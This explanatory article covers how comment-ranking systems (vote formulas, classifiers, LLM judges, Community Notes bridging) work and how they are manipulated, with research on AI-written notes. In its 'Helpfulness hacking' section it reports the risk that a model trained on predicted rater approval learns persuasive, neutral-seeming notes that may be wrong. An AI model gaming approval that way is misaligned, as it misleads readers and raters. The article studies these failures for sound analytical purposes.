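# How comment ranking systems that favour balanced or informative content are manipulated, and how they can resist

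## What do systems that favour informative or balanced comments measure?

Comment ranking is the ordering of the replies that readers leave under a news article, a video or a social media post. *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (Böwing and Gildersleve, 2024) cites research showing that users of some platforms viewed only 3% of comments, and that most people never change the default sort. Whoever sets the default therefore largely decides which comments other people see.

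For a long time, sites usually sorted comments by time or popularity. Sorting by popularity favours early comments, because more people see them, and leads some people to write for upvotes. Civil commenters who meet a wave of disapproval tend to withdraw. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (Saltz, Jalan and Acosta, 2024), from Google's Jigsaw unit, notes that many news sites closed their comment sections rather than moderate abuse, and that moderation had concentrated on removing bad comments. The paper proposes ranking good comments higher. Several large platforms have moved the same way. The New York Times and the Wall Street Journal have filtered or reordered comments with software that rates their wording, Facebook has ranked comments partly by whether different kinds of people like them, and X shows a user-written correction only when people who usually disagree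 with each other find it helpful.

These systems rank comments by a number that a "scorer" gives each one. There are four kinds of scorer: vote formulas, text classifiers, large language models used as judges, and measures of approval across opposing groups. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes scoring rules that can work from a comment's text alone from rules that depend on who approves of it. The distinction affects manipulation, because a person has to change the wording to move a text-based score and the votes to move an approval-based one.

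### Vote formulas

The simplest scorer subtracts downvotes from upvotes. *How Not To Sort By Average Rating* (Miller, 2009) uses small examples to show why this fails. An item with 600 positive and 400 negative ratings has a net score of 200 and 60% approval. An item with 5,500 positive and 4,500 negative ratings ranks above it, with a net score of 1,000 but only 55% approval. Dividing upvotes by total votes fixes this, but then an item with two upvotes and no downvotes ranks above one with 100 upvotes and one downvote.

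Miller's remedy comes from a 1927 result by the statistician Edwin Wilson. It treats the votes so far as a sample and asks how low the true share of upvotes could plausibly be. With p for the observed share of upvotes, n for the number of votes and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the score is the lower end of the confidence interval:

score = ( p + z²/2n − z·√[ ( p(1 − p) + z²/4n ) / n ] ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

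With few votes, the interval is wide and its lower end is small, so a new comment starts near the bottom and can climb as it gathers votes. Reddit adopted the formula for its "best" sort in 2009. Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) quotes the explanation cartoonist Randall Munroe wrote for Reddit, in which a comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote can outrank one with 40 and 20. The formula gives the following scores for these cases.

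| Upvotes / downvotes | Net votes | Share of upvotes | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 / 400 | 200 | 60% | 0.57 |
| 5,500 / 4,500 | 1,000 | 55% | 0.54 |
| 2 / 0 | 2 | 100% | 0.34 |
| 100 / 1 | 99 | 99% | 0.95 |
| 10 / 1 | 9 | 91% | 0.62 |
| 40 / 20 | 20 | 67% | 0.54 |

The forum LessWrong adopted Reddit's code soon afterwards. The announcement, *New best comment sorting system*, explains that this helps because ranking by net votes can leave a good late comment stuck near the bottom, since few people scroll far enough to vote on it.

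So the lower bound is a better estimate, but it still estimates the share of voters who press the up arrow. It also assumes that each vote is an independent draw from one population of readers. Ten accounts controlled by one person violate that assumption, and the formula does not detect the violation.

Even honest votes reflect only one idea of quality. Böwing and Gildersleve tested this on 1.2 million comments from the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, which hosts one of the largest German-language forums. The comments appeared under 5,874 articles from September and October 2022. Readers could vote each comment up or down, and staff or volunteer community guides pinned 0.5% of comments to the top as editors' picks. The researchers fitted regression models to see which features were associated with votes and which with pins.

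Editors tended to pin longer comments with a wider vocabulary and harder sentences, while readers on balance preferred shorter, simpler ones. A rise of one standard deviation in lexical diversity (the variety of words in a comment) went with about 73% higher odds of a pin but a ratio of upvotes to downvotes about 3% lower. Comments with more varied words drew more upvotes, but their downvotes rose by a larger proportion. Given the same votes, a site that sorts by upvotes alone will therefore favour these comments, and a site that sorts by the ratio will slightly disfavour them. Readers also favoured well-known authors: one standard deviation more followers went with an 18% higher ratio of upvotes to downvotes.

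Across the 1,511 discussions with pinned comments, the editors' picks and the most upvoted comments overlapped by 59.5% on average. An earlier study of the New York Times found an overlap of 17.2%. The Austrian figure probably overstates the agreement, because everyone can easily see and vote for a pinned comment. Böwing and Gildersleve also replayed the discussions under 66 combinations of sorting rules, and the largest shifts in what appeared first came from models that predicted upvotes or editors' picks. This is partly because the models used the same features that the test measured. Even so, the result suggests that a ranking trained on past choices can exaggerate them, for example by turning editors' preference for rich vocabulary into a much stronger one.

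### Text classifiers

A text classifier takes the words of a comment and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, for some attribute. Developers train it on comments that people have labelled. The best-known example is Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* describes its purpose as predicting how others in a conversation are likely to perceive a comment, so its scores don't measure whether the comment is true. The main attribute is toxicity, which Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that would probably make someone leave. Other attributes include insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity.

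Jigsaw later added experimental attributes for positive qualities in conversation, which its researchers call "bridging" attributes. Kyrychenko et al. (2025) used the Perspective definitions of seven such attributes (personal story, compassion, respect, affinity, curiosity, reasoning and nuance) to study which chatbot replies people rate highly. A site can sort comments by any of these attributes, or by a blend, to put those that sound thoughtful at the top.

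Saltz and colleagues ran the most direct early test of whether such sorting improves a comment section. They recruited 500 American news readers, 125 for each of four orderings, and kept 460 entries after removing 40 for reasons such as finishing the survey implausibly fast or taking it under more than one ordering. One group saw the ten comments that the New York Times site displayed first. Each of the other three groups saw the ten comments that scored highest on a single classifier, for constructiveness (specific or well-reasoned points without disrespect), curiosity (attempts to clarify or ask follow-up questions) or personal stories. Every participant scrolled through two mock-up threads, one under a list of the best restaurants in New York and one under a political opinion piece, and then rated them.

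The political thread improved most. Readers' ratings of its informativeness rose from 2.13 in the original order to 2.65 under the curiosity ranking and 2.69 under the constructiveness ranking. Trustworthiness rose from 1.89 to 2.33 and 2.35, and interest from 2.21 to 2.59 and 2.63, while perceived hostility fell from 4.53 to 4.16 and 4.14. Readers were no more likely to say they would return. Ranking by personal stories made no significant difference to the political thread, where some participants saw the stories as emotional or biased, but it made the restaurant thread seem more informative. Ranking by curiosity did not help the restaurant thread, and one participant complained that "nobody [was] really giving any information". Others found the constructive comments tiring because of their length.

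This modest change produced real gains in how a thread feels. But the researchers measured only readers' impressions after a minute or two with ten comments, and did not check whether the comments that readers found more trustworthy were more accurate. Ordering comments by tone raised perceived trustworthiness, which is good when the polite comments are also sound, but could also help people who write false comments in a polite tone.

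Classifiers also fairly often fail to measure what they are meant to. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that only half of participants agreed with Perspective about content it had rated 90% likely to be toxic. Instagram's classifier caught just 27% of the comments that a majority rated as toxic. Adjusting the cut-off to each individual improved accuracy by 86%, which suggests that much of the error was disagreement among readers about what counts as toxic. Revel and colleagues cite studies in which civility classifiers disproportionately flagged comments in African-American English and comments that described encounters with racism. A ranking that uses such scores demotes people whose comments were civil.

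Perspective will stay active only until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw will not directly help sites move to another service. It attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities and falling demand for a standalone tool. The closure will also affect research. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) found 241 research papers about or using the service. Apart from 18 critiques of it, 83 tested it as a baseline, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 to filter training data for language models and 61 to evaluate such models. Vendors now offer substitutes. Moderation API's *Perspective API alternative*, for instance, advertises a service that returns scores on the same 0 to 1 scale. The two services can still score the same comment differently, so a site that keeps its old cut-off may filter a different set of comments.

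### LLM judges

The other replacement is a general-purpose language model. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, advise sites that used the Perspective plug-in to switch to such models through Discourse's own AI plug-in, which can sort incoming posts by instructions that the site's owner writes. Larger platforms are considering the same change. The Jerusalem Post's *CyberWell publishes guidelines to ensure AI safety standards, combat hate* reports that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, asked the public for input on using large language models in content moderation.

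An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares texts. The operator writes the criterion in ordinary words ("rate from 1 to 10 how fairly this comment presents the opposing view"), adds the comment and perhaps the article above it, and reads the answer. The operator can change the criterion in an afternoon because there is no need to collect labels or train a new model. The judge can also use context that a toxicity classifier never receives, such as the article, to assess whether the comment responds to it.

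The drawback of this flexibility is that a prompt for "balance" leaves the definition to the model, and that definition may change when the operator switches to a newer model. A trained classifier, by contrast, has a fixed target that outsiders can audit against labelled data. Surface features such as length and confident phrasing can also affect the model's verdict, a bias that the experiments on automated scorers measure in some detail.

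### Diverse approval

The fourth family of systems ranks comments using information about which part of the audience is voting. Ranking this way, instead of by total engagement, is called bridging-based ranking. Vote formulas don't use this information, and text-based scorers use no information about the audience.

Revel and colleagues give the simplest version. Divide users into groups that usually disagree, work out the share of each group that approves of a comment, and take the smallest share:

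diverse approval of comment *i* = the minimum, over all groups *g*, of (members of *g* who approve of *i*) ÷ (size of *g*)

Suppose there are two groups of 100 people. Comment A wins approval from 90 people in one group and 10 in the other, while comment B wins 45 in each. A leads by 100 to 90 on total approvals, but B ranks first on diverse approval, the lower of the two groups' approval rates, by 0.45 to 0.10. If the last ten people in A's friendly group also approve it, its total rises to 110 but its diverse approval stays at 0.10. One more approval from the other group would raise it to 0.11. The main attraction of this rule is that extra approvals from a comment's own side don't raise its score, but it also gives a lot of influence to a few approvals that appear to come from the other side.

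Other versions use a less strict rule than the minimum. Some multiply the groups' approval rates together, which gives A 0.09 and B about 0.20. The choice of groups matters more than the formula, and operators either define the groups in advance or infer them from behaviour. Facebook has used diverse approval to rank comments, as have public consultation tools such as Polis and Remesh.

Revel and colleagues cite research in which diverse approval tended to go with less toxic and more informative comments than raw engagement did. This is plausible, since a group is unlikely to approve of a comment that insults it. But the association is loose. Comment B wins although 110 of the 200 people did not approve of it, and bland comments can do well because nobody minds them. Revel and colleagues give the example of a forum for fans of two rival basketball teams, where the only posts with support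 on both sides are about a player who once played for both. A strict bridging rule would fill the page with posts about that player. The remedy Revel and colleagues propose, justified representation, guarantees sizeable groups a place among the chosen comments.

### How Community Notes turns ratings into a score

Community Notes on X, the largest working example of bridging, scores short corrections rather than ordinary comments. It began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes under posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X tells its users that a note appears once enough contributors "from different points of view" have rated it helpful. Meta, TikTok and Google now run similar systems. Meta's *Community Notes*, a page updated in September 2026, presents the feature as a way of adding context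 without relying on third-party fact-checkers. Because X publishes its code and ratings, far more is known about how its scorer behaves than about any other.

Birdwatch at first used a plain supermajority: a note needed 84% helpful ratings. Researchers soon pointed out that an organised group could supply those. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the replacement, a technique called matrix factorisation that recommender systems use to predict which films a customer will like. Here it predicts each rating, coded as 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful (and later 0.5 for somewhat helpful):

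predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The global mean captures how generous raters are overall, and the rater intercept captures how generous an individual rater is. The rater factor and note factor represent viewpoint. The fitting procedure infers the rater factor from a person's past ratings, not from any stated politics, so people who tend to rate alike get similar factors. A note that appeals to raters with positive factors gets a positive factor too, which makes the product of the two factors positive for its likely supporters and negative for its likely opponents. The note intercept, which is the note's score, captures what generosity and shared viewpoint can't explain.

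Support from only one side ends up mostly in the last term because of how the model is fitted. The fitting procedure looks for values that reproduce the observed ratings, but penalises values that differ from zero. Suppose that only people on one side have rated a note, all of them favourably. The model could reproduce their ratings by raising the note's intercept or by giving the note a factor on the same side as its supporters. Wojcik and colleagues set the penalty weight at 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for factors. Changing the factor therefore adds less to the penalty, so the model accounts for these ratings mostly through the factor.

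For example, suppose the global mean and the raters' own intercepts predict 0.4 for a note that everyone rates 1, which leaves 0.6 to account for. Only the note's own intercept and factor can change. If all the raters have a factor of 1, the best fit puts about 0.5 into the viewpoint term and only about 0.10 into the intercept. If they all have a factor of 0.5, the intercept is about 0.25. But if half have a factor of +1 and half have −1, a note factor can't improve the fit, because it would raise the prediction for one half and lower it equally for the other, and the intercept rises above 0.5.

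A note is "currently rated helpful", and appears under the post, when its intercept reaches 0.40. It is rated not helpful at −0.08 or below, and needs more ratings if it falls in between. In the example, only the note with support on both sides reaches 0.40. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by January 2025 the system held 126.9 million ratings on 1.85 million notes. Of those notes, 7.9% had helpful status, 4.0% had not-helpful status and 88.1% still needed more ratings.

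The 2022 design also screened the raters. It set aside notes with fewer than five ratings and people who had made fewer than ten, ran the model once, and then dropped anyone whose early ratings matched the provisional outcome less than 66% of the time. It also excluded ratings from note authors with a poor record. These filters removed roughly half of the raters and ratings before the final run. Selecting people who agreed with the eventual verdict keeps out careless raters, but it may also keep out some who were right when the majority was wrong.

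Wojcik and colleagues, all of whom worked at Twitter, tested whether the chosen notes informed readers. In a survey experiment in December 2021, people who saw notes picked by matrix factorisation were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes that passed the old supermajority rule, the reduction was 22%. In a second survey, in April 2022, notes picked by matrix factorisation cut agreement by 26%. On the live site, readers who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost. This is the strongest evidence that any of the four families delivers something close to what its users want. However, the survey counted a note as informative if it lowered agreement with the post, which a persuasive but mistaken note would also do.

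### Proxies and the people who exploit them

Readers want comments that are accurate, fair and useful, but every scoring system measures a proxy for those qualities. A vote formula estimates how many voters clicked up. A text classifier estimates how people would perceive the wording, and an LLM judge gives a verdict that depends on the prompt and the text. Diverse approval records who pressed "helpful" and how those people voted before. A proxy stops working when someone finds an easier way to score well than writing a good comment. A superficially balanced comment, for example, presents a false or one-sided claim in a civil tone, with a small concession and a couple of citations, so that it looks fair without being fair.

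Someone trying to manipulate a ranking always controls the text they write, and may also control accounts and the ratings those accounts give. Accounts are harder to get, and how hard depends on the platform. The Birdwatch pilot required a verified phone number from a trusted American carrier, two-factor authentication and a clean record for the past year. Community Notes contributors choose which notes to rate, so a group can direct its votes at a target. Text alone is enough to try to manipulate classifiers and LLM judges. Manipulating vote formulas and bridging models also takes accounts, and for a bridging model those accounts must appear to disagree with one another.

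Manipulators also have different aims. Promoting a comment means lifting it into the few places that people read, or over a display threshold. Burying one can be easier, because on Community Notes a note that stalls at 0.39, just under the display threshold, stays hidden, like a note with a very low score. Passing a filter requires the least, because a hostile comment only has to be worded so that its toxicity score falls just under the site's cut-off.

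Attackers have to guess less when they know more about how a system scores comments. Reddit's formula has been public since 2009, so anyone can calculate how many votes a comment needs. Perspective would score any text sent to it, so a writer could redraft a sentence until its score dropped. An operator can keep an LLM judge's prompt private, although a writer can guess that it asks for fairness and evidence. Community Notes is the most exposed by design, because X publishes the code and, after a 48-hour delay, the ratings so that outsiders can audit the results. An attacker can use the same files to estimate every rater's factor and how far each note is from the 0.40 threshold. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on the system at X, assume an attacker with this information and show that a handful of well-placed accounts can manufacture agreement between camps.

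## Why do human raters accept comments that only look balanced?

A rater can judge a comment's tone in a few seconds, but judging whether it is fair takes longer because the rater has to open the sources and find out what the writer left out. Most signs of balance are in the wording, so a writer can add them without changing the argument, and a careful, honest rater may still approve the result.

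On X, the rating form adds to the problem. According to *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), raters can call a note helpful because it is clear, cites good sources, addresses the post's claim, provides important context or uses neutral language, but not because it is accurate. They can select "incorrect information" only as a reason for rejecting a note, so a rater who has not noticed an error reports nothing about accuracy.

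### Forms of superficial balance

The easiest way to look balanced is to make a token concession. The writer grants the other side a minor point, such as its good intentions, and then argues as though that side had no evidence. Selective framing is harder to spot because every statement can be true. The writer reports the facts that point one way and omits the rest. False balance gives a weak case as much space as a strong one, so a nearly settled question looks open. A writer can also cite a reputable page that does not support the claim, or state something false in the calm tone of a report.

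A reader can spot an empty concession by rereading the comment, and may spot a bad citation by clicking on it. Selective framing is harder to catch because each sentence will pass a fact-check, and only someone who knows the rest of the evidence will notice what was left out.

Suppose that a council closes Mill Street to cars on Saturdays for a three-month trial. It surveys the street's 40 shops, and 26 report higher takings, 9 report lower takings and 5 report no change. The ambulance service tells the council that its crews can get past the removable barriers without delay. A resident who dislikes the closure writes:

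> This closure is a disaster. It is killing the shops, and someone will die when an ambulance can't get through. Only idiots who never spend a penny in town support it. Open the street again now.

Few raters would call this balanced. The same resident, perhaps with help from a language model, could turn it into the following, with a link to the council's survey at the end:

> I can see why families enjoy a car-free Saturday, and I respect those who support the trial. But there are two sides to this. The council's own survey shows that the closure is hurting local trade, with nine shops reporting lower takings, and residents have raised concerns about ambulance access. Perhaps the fairest step would be to reopen the street while we look for a solution that works for everyone.

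| | Blunt comment | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 36 | 70 |
| Insults | One | None |
| Concessions to supporters | None | Two |
| Sources cited | None | The council's survey |
| What the writer wants | Reopen the street | Reopen the street |
| The 26 shops that earned more | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| The ambulance service's answer | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The rewrite scores better on everything a rater can see at a glance, but it makes the same demand and leaves out the same two facts. It is also worse in one respect, because it falsely claims that the survey shows harm to local trade, and its link makes that claim look backed by the council. In fact, almost two thirds of the shops gained. The blunt comment also says that the closure is killing the shops, but most readers would take that as an outburst.

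An opponent of the closure could write a fair comment: "Most shops are doing better, but nine have lost money, and I'd reopen the street until the council helps them." This takes a side and describes the evidence accurately. It is also shorter and less conciliatory than the rewrite, so it might well score lower. To tell the two apart, a rater can ask what someone who had read only that comment would guess the survey found.

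### Rewriting with a language model

Rewrites of this kind change how people see a comment. Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online*, ran experiments with 600 paid online workers from India and the United States. The workers read Reddit threads about homophobia and Islamophobia, many of them hostile, and judged or wrote replies.

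In the first main experiment, the researchers had GPT-4 write pairs of replies that took the same side. One reply in each pair argued step by step for its position. The other acknowledged contrasting views and looked for a middle ground, a style the researchers call dialectical. Workers judged the dialectical reply more constructive in 68% of 396 comparisons. GPT-4, given the same task, chose it in 84%.

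The reasons workers gave don't quite match their choices. They most often credited a reply with offering solutions (23% of reasons) or using logic and facts (21%), and less often with balance or politeness (18% each). Yet the dialectical replies could contain few facts. In the paper's American example, the step-by-step reply cites specific laws that restrict gay and transgender people. The dialectical reply says that some people find the advocacy forceful and others find it necessary, recommends respectful dialogue, and contains almost nothing a reader could check.

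In the second main experiment, just over 100 workers each wrote replies to two threads. Half worked alone. The other half wrote a first draft and then asked GPT-4 to improve it, using ready-made instructions such as one to balance contrasting views. They could accept, edit, reject or regenerate GPT-4's version. A separate group of 157 workers then compared 727 pairs of replies without checking any facts. They preferred the co-written reply to the unaided one in 64% of cases, and a reply written entirely by GPT-4 to the unaided one in 74%. The paper also reports that people were 8.51 times more likely to choose GPT-4's reply, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the actual split was about three to one.

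The researchers also measured how the drafts changed when writers used the model's suggestions. The average length rose from 49 to 73 words, Perspective API's toxicity score fell from 0.18 to 0.08, and a measure of positive sentiment rose from 0.12 to 0.67. Words that link an argument together, such as "therefore", became more common even after adjusting for length. The researchers count a higher readability score as another improvement, but the index they used estimates the years of schooling a reader needs, which rose from about 6 to almost 15. People judged the replies more constructive even though they had become harder to read.

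Most final versions kept the writer's opinion. They were fairly close in meaning to the drafts, with an average similarity of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, although they shared fewer words (0.38). The researchers also read the replies and found 12 cases (12.7%) in which GPT-4 had changed the writer's view, mostly where that view was mixed. One Indian participant wanted to protect gay people's rights but opposed same-sex marriage, and the model wrote in favour of it. Another called Muslims "hardcore", which the model changed to "deep-seated religious commitment". Participants accepted 62% of the suggestions without changes.

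The changed opinions are the main worry for honest users, because a ranking may then reward a view the writer doesn't hold. The opinion usually survives rewording, though, which is more useful to manipulators. Someone with a fixed position can have it reworded, discard any version that changes it and post one that readers find more constructive. The experiment did not test whether readers would accept false claims in this form, and its topics were largely matters of values. Community Notes, where writers have to cite a source, provides better evidence on accuracy.

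### How often approved notes misuse their sources

Wu and colleagues collected the English-language notes on X up to 4 August 2025 and used a medical language model to pick out those about health, which gave them 30,791 notes on 25,484 posts. The crowd had reached a verdict on only 3,713 of these notes, judging 2,971 helpful and 742 unhelpful. The researchers combined the 634 unhelpful notes that had working links with 634 helpful ones to make a balanced benchmark of 1,268.

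The researchers then put each note through three checks in order and dropped any note that failed one. The relevance check tested whether any cited source contained useful information about the post's claim. The correctness check tested whether the note distorted its sources. The helpfulness check tested whether the note met X's criteria. GPT-4.1 ran the first two checks, and a smaller model that the researchers had trained on the crowd's past verdicts ran the third. The percentages below are from the paper, and the counts are calculated from them.

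| Notes still passing after each check | Crowd rated helpful | Crowd rated not helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 566 of 634 (89.27%) | 453 of 634 (71.45%) |
| Correctness | 477 (75.24%) | 281 (44.32%) |
| Helpfulness | 464 (73.19%) | 35 (5.52%) |

More than a quarter of the notes the crowd had approved therefore failed, nearly all of them because of their sources. One post claimed that the American Heart Association had blamed COVID-19 vaccines for heart disease in 90% of vaccinated people. The approved note cited a page from the association about heart disease in general that does not mention the vaccines. Two experts reviewed the 89 approved notes that cited relevant sources but misrepresented them. Some made claims that the source did not support. Others distorted or selectively reported the source, or drew a broader conclusion than it allowed. Wu and colleagues conclude from these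 failures that raters "often reward stylistic fluency over factual rigor".

The figures show that raters miss bad citations. They are weaker evidence that fluent writing is the reason, because the researchers did not measure how fluent the notes were or vary the style while keeping the facts the same. Some raters may not open the links, and others may approve a note because they already know that the post is false. The votes still carry information about accuracy, since 75% of the approved notes passed the first two checks, compared with 44% of the rejected ones.

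Language models made these judgements and can make mistakes, so the researchers asked three graduate students to review 100 of GPT-4.1's relevance decisions and 100 of its correctness decisions. The majority of the students agreed with the model in all 100 relevance cases and in 99 of the correctness cases. The helpfulness model's accuracy against the crowd's verdicts, averaged over the two classes, was 81% on 1,000 notes it had not seen. Its errors would hardly matter, because it removed only 13 of the 634 approved notes.

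The near-perfect agreement is limited evidence that the model judged the notes correctly, because the students saw its decision and reasoning and only had to say whether these were acceptable. Having people judge the notes independently would have been a harder test. The researchers describe the exercise as a sanity check. It also could not detect errors caused by missing source text. For each source, both the model and the students saw only the passage of about 400 words most similar to the post. A note could therefore be wrongly failed if its human writer had drawn on another part of the page, so the true failure rate may be lower.

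A badly cited note can still be true. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research in which medical professionals judged 98% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes on X to be accurate. This is compatible with the study by Wu and colleagues, because the professionals judged whether notes were true, while GPT-4.1 judged whether they were faithful to their sources. Together, the two studies suggest that raters of health notes are fairly good at rejecting false statements and worse at checking citations. COVID-19 vaccines are a topic with clear answers and plenty of well-informed raters. Poor citation checking should matter more on less familiar topics, where raters have little to go on except the citation.

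### Helpfulness hacking

The gap between approval and accuracy becomes more dangerous when a program writes the notes and learns from the ratings. Li, De and colleagues (2025), who include three members of X's Community Notes team, call this danger "helpfulness hacking" in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. They support letting language models write notes as long as humans do all the rating, but they worry that a model trained to raise its helpfulness score may learn to write persuasive notes that only seem neutral and may be wrong.

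Their proposal for training such a model shows how this could happen. A second model learns to predict how different kinds of raters would rate a draft. A program combines these predictions into the note intercept that the draft would probably earn, and training rewards the writing model for drafts with a high predicted intercept. No step checks the facts directly, so accuracy affects the reward only as far as raters notice errors.

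If a model writes ten drafts about one post from the same evidence, they will probably differ little in accuracy and a good deal in wording, so choosing the draft with the highest predicted score mostly means choosing the best wording. Repeated thousands of times in training, this teaches the model which phrases win approval, even if it has no intention to deceive. Li and colleagues add that the risk could grow as models get better at assembling what looks like strong evidence for almost any claim. They ran no experiment, so this is a prediction, but it assumes only that raters' approval can differ from accuracy, and the health notes show that approval does differ from good sourcing.

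Notes may also all begin to sound the same. Li and colleagues expect a model that only maximises its predicted score to settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. Bridging already favours wording that nobody minds, and that wording is often vague. For example, "The survey of Mill Street shops had mixed results" would annoy hardly anyone, but it would hide the fact that most shops gained. Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding models for notes with a new style or framing, and keeping human writers in the system.

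There is little evidence so far on whether writing with a model makes comments more alike. In the experiment by Shahid and colleagues, co-written replies to the same thread from people on the same side were no more similar in meaning than unaided ones, and their vocabulary was more varied. But each co-written reply began with a person's own draft, and nobody was training the model on ratings.

### AI-written notes on X

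X has since put much of this into practice. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that admitted its first AI writer in September 2025. Developers run accounts that fetch posts where users have asked for a note or shown doubt, research those posts and submit notes. X labels these notes as AI-generated, and human contributors rate them like any others.

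R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study from a free-market think tank in Washington, found that 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total, between September 2025 and March 2026. X showed 18.0% of these notes, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Among the notes that received a verdict, raters found 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human notes helpful. Raters praised the AI notes for their directness, sourcing and neutral tone. Their most common complaint was that a note was unnecessary. R Street Institute's *New R Street Study* attributes this complaint to AI accounts correcting posts that make no factual claim.

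These comparisons favour the AI writers because the two groups work on different posts under different rules. AI accounts choose from posts that users have already flagged, and X limits how many notes an account can submit if few of its notes succeed. X also screens the AI accounts before their notes reach raters, which partly explains the neutral tone that raters praise. In the version that Miller and colleagues describe, an account's recent notes have to score well enough on a classifier called ClaimOpinion, which predicts whether raters will see a note as addressing the claim without adding opinion.

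Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, made a closer comparison by building an AI writer and running it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It posted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. The analysis covered 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Share shown on X | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Average note score, using only raters who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |
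| Favourable raters who ticked "good sources" | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Favourable raters who ticked "unbiased language" | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Critical raters who ticked "argumentative or biased" | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Critical raters who ticked "note not needed" | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Critical raters who ticked "incorrect" | 24.0% | 22.6% |

On these posts X showed human notes more often, which Li and Bakker explain mainly by timing. An AI writer has to wait until enough users have flagged a post, so where a post had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes had a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22, and the scoring model holds down the scores of notes with few ratings. The share of human notes shown on these posts was about twice the 8.9% that R Street Institute found for human notes in general over a similar period, which suggests that much of the AI advantage in R Street's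 study came from the choice of posts.

AI notes received higher individual ratings than human notes overall. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, raters near the political centre gave AI notes about 0.10 more than human notes, which averaged 0.785. Left-leaning raters showed nearly the same preference. Right-leaning raters gave AI notes only about 0.01 more, and according to the main fitted model, raters far enough to the right preferred human notes. In 21,978 comparisons, one person had rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. The two notes received the same rating in 71.0% of these comparisons, the AI note was rated higher in 15.8%, and the human note was rated higher in about 13%.

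Since then AI writers have taken over a large part of the program. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* counted eight AI contributors behind 50.3% of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reports that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the program. According to company figures from Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, X's AI writer, the Community Writer, produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown in June 2026, while using 22% of the ratings. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones, so AI and human writers often cover different posts.

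The Community Writer is close to the arrangement that Li and colleagues had warned about, and three people co-wrote both papers. One of its two writing models is a version of the company's Grok model trained further on what people previously found helpful. Each model drafts up to three notes, and the system keeps the draft that ClaimOpinion scores highest. Further models then reject notes that seem unlikely to win approval. After a note is posted, another model monitors the first ratings, from the third onwards, and deletes the note if its prospects look poor. This usefully saves time for volunteers, who are in short supply, but nearly every stage selects for expected approval.

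### Better or only more agreeable?

Some evidence suggests that AI notes have more substance than human ones. Li and Bakker found that their AI writer cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, against 1.6% of human notes, while human writers were more than four times as likely to cite posts on X. On a 0-to-5 rating of news sites' factual reporting, the AI writer's sources averaged 3.48 and the human writers' sources 3.21. These ratings covered only 58% of the AI links and 38% of the human ones, and they measure the site's reputation, so a note can cite a highly rated site and still misreport the article.

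In the health study, three annotators compared AI and human notes on 100 posts without knowing which was which. They preferred the notes by OpenAI's o3 model in 87% of pairs, on criteria that included accuracy and neutrality. In the staged checks, o3's notes passed 92% of the time, compared with 73% for crowd-approved human notes on the same posts. However, the models wrote their notes from the same short passages that GPT-4.1 used to check them, whereas human writers may have used the whole page. That gives the AI notes an advantage unrelated to accuracy.

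Another of X's experiments offers some evidence that raters respond to content. Since February 2026, Grok has drafted X's Collaborative Notes and revised them after contributors rate them and suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions up to May. Scores rose most after suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim, and Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context. If raters cared only about tone, changes to the main claim should not have helped so much. However, raters might prefer a new claim because they agree with it, and Collaborative Notes were less likely to be displayed than notes written by people alone or AI alone.

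The tags in Li and Bakker's study support the less flattering view. AI notes did better than human notes on sources and tone, but critical raters ticked "incorrect" about equally often for both, with no statistically significant difference. This comparison is imperfect because it covers only raters who had some complaint, and AI notes drew fewer complaints. On present evidence, AI notes are more neutral and somewhat better sourced than human ones, but it is unclear whether they are more accurate.

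Neutral wording has limits on the most heated topics. DiResta, who studies election rumours and runs an AI note writer, describes claims that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the governor of California and law enforcement disputed the claims. People and AI accounts submitted corrections, but none passed the rating process. So an agreeable tone helps most when raters have no strong reason to resist the content, which is also when they have least reason to check it.

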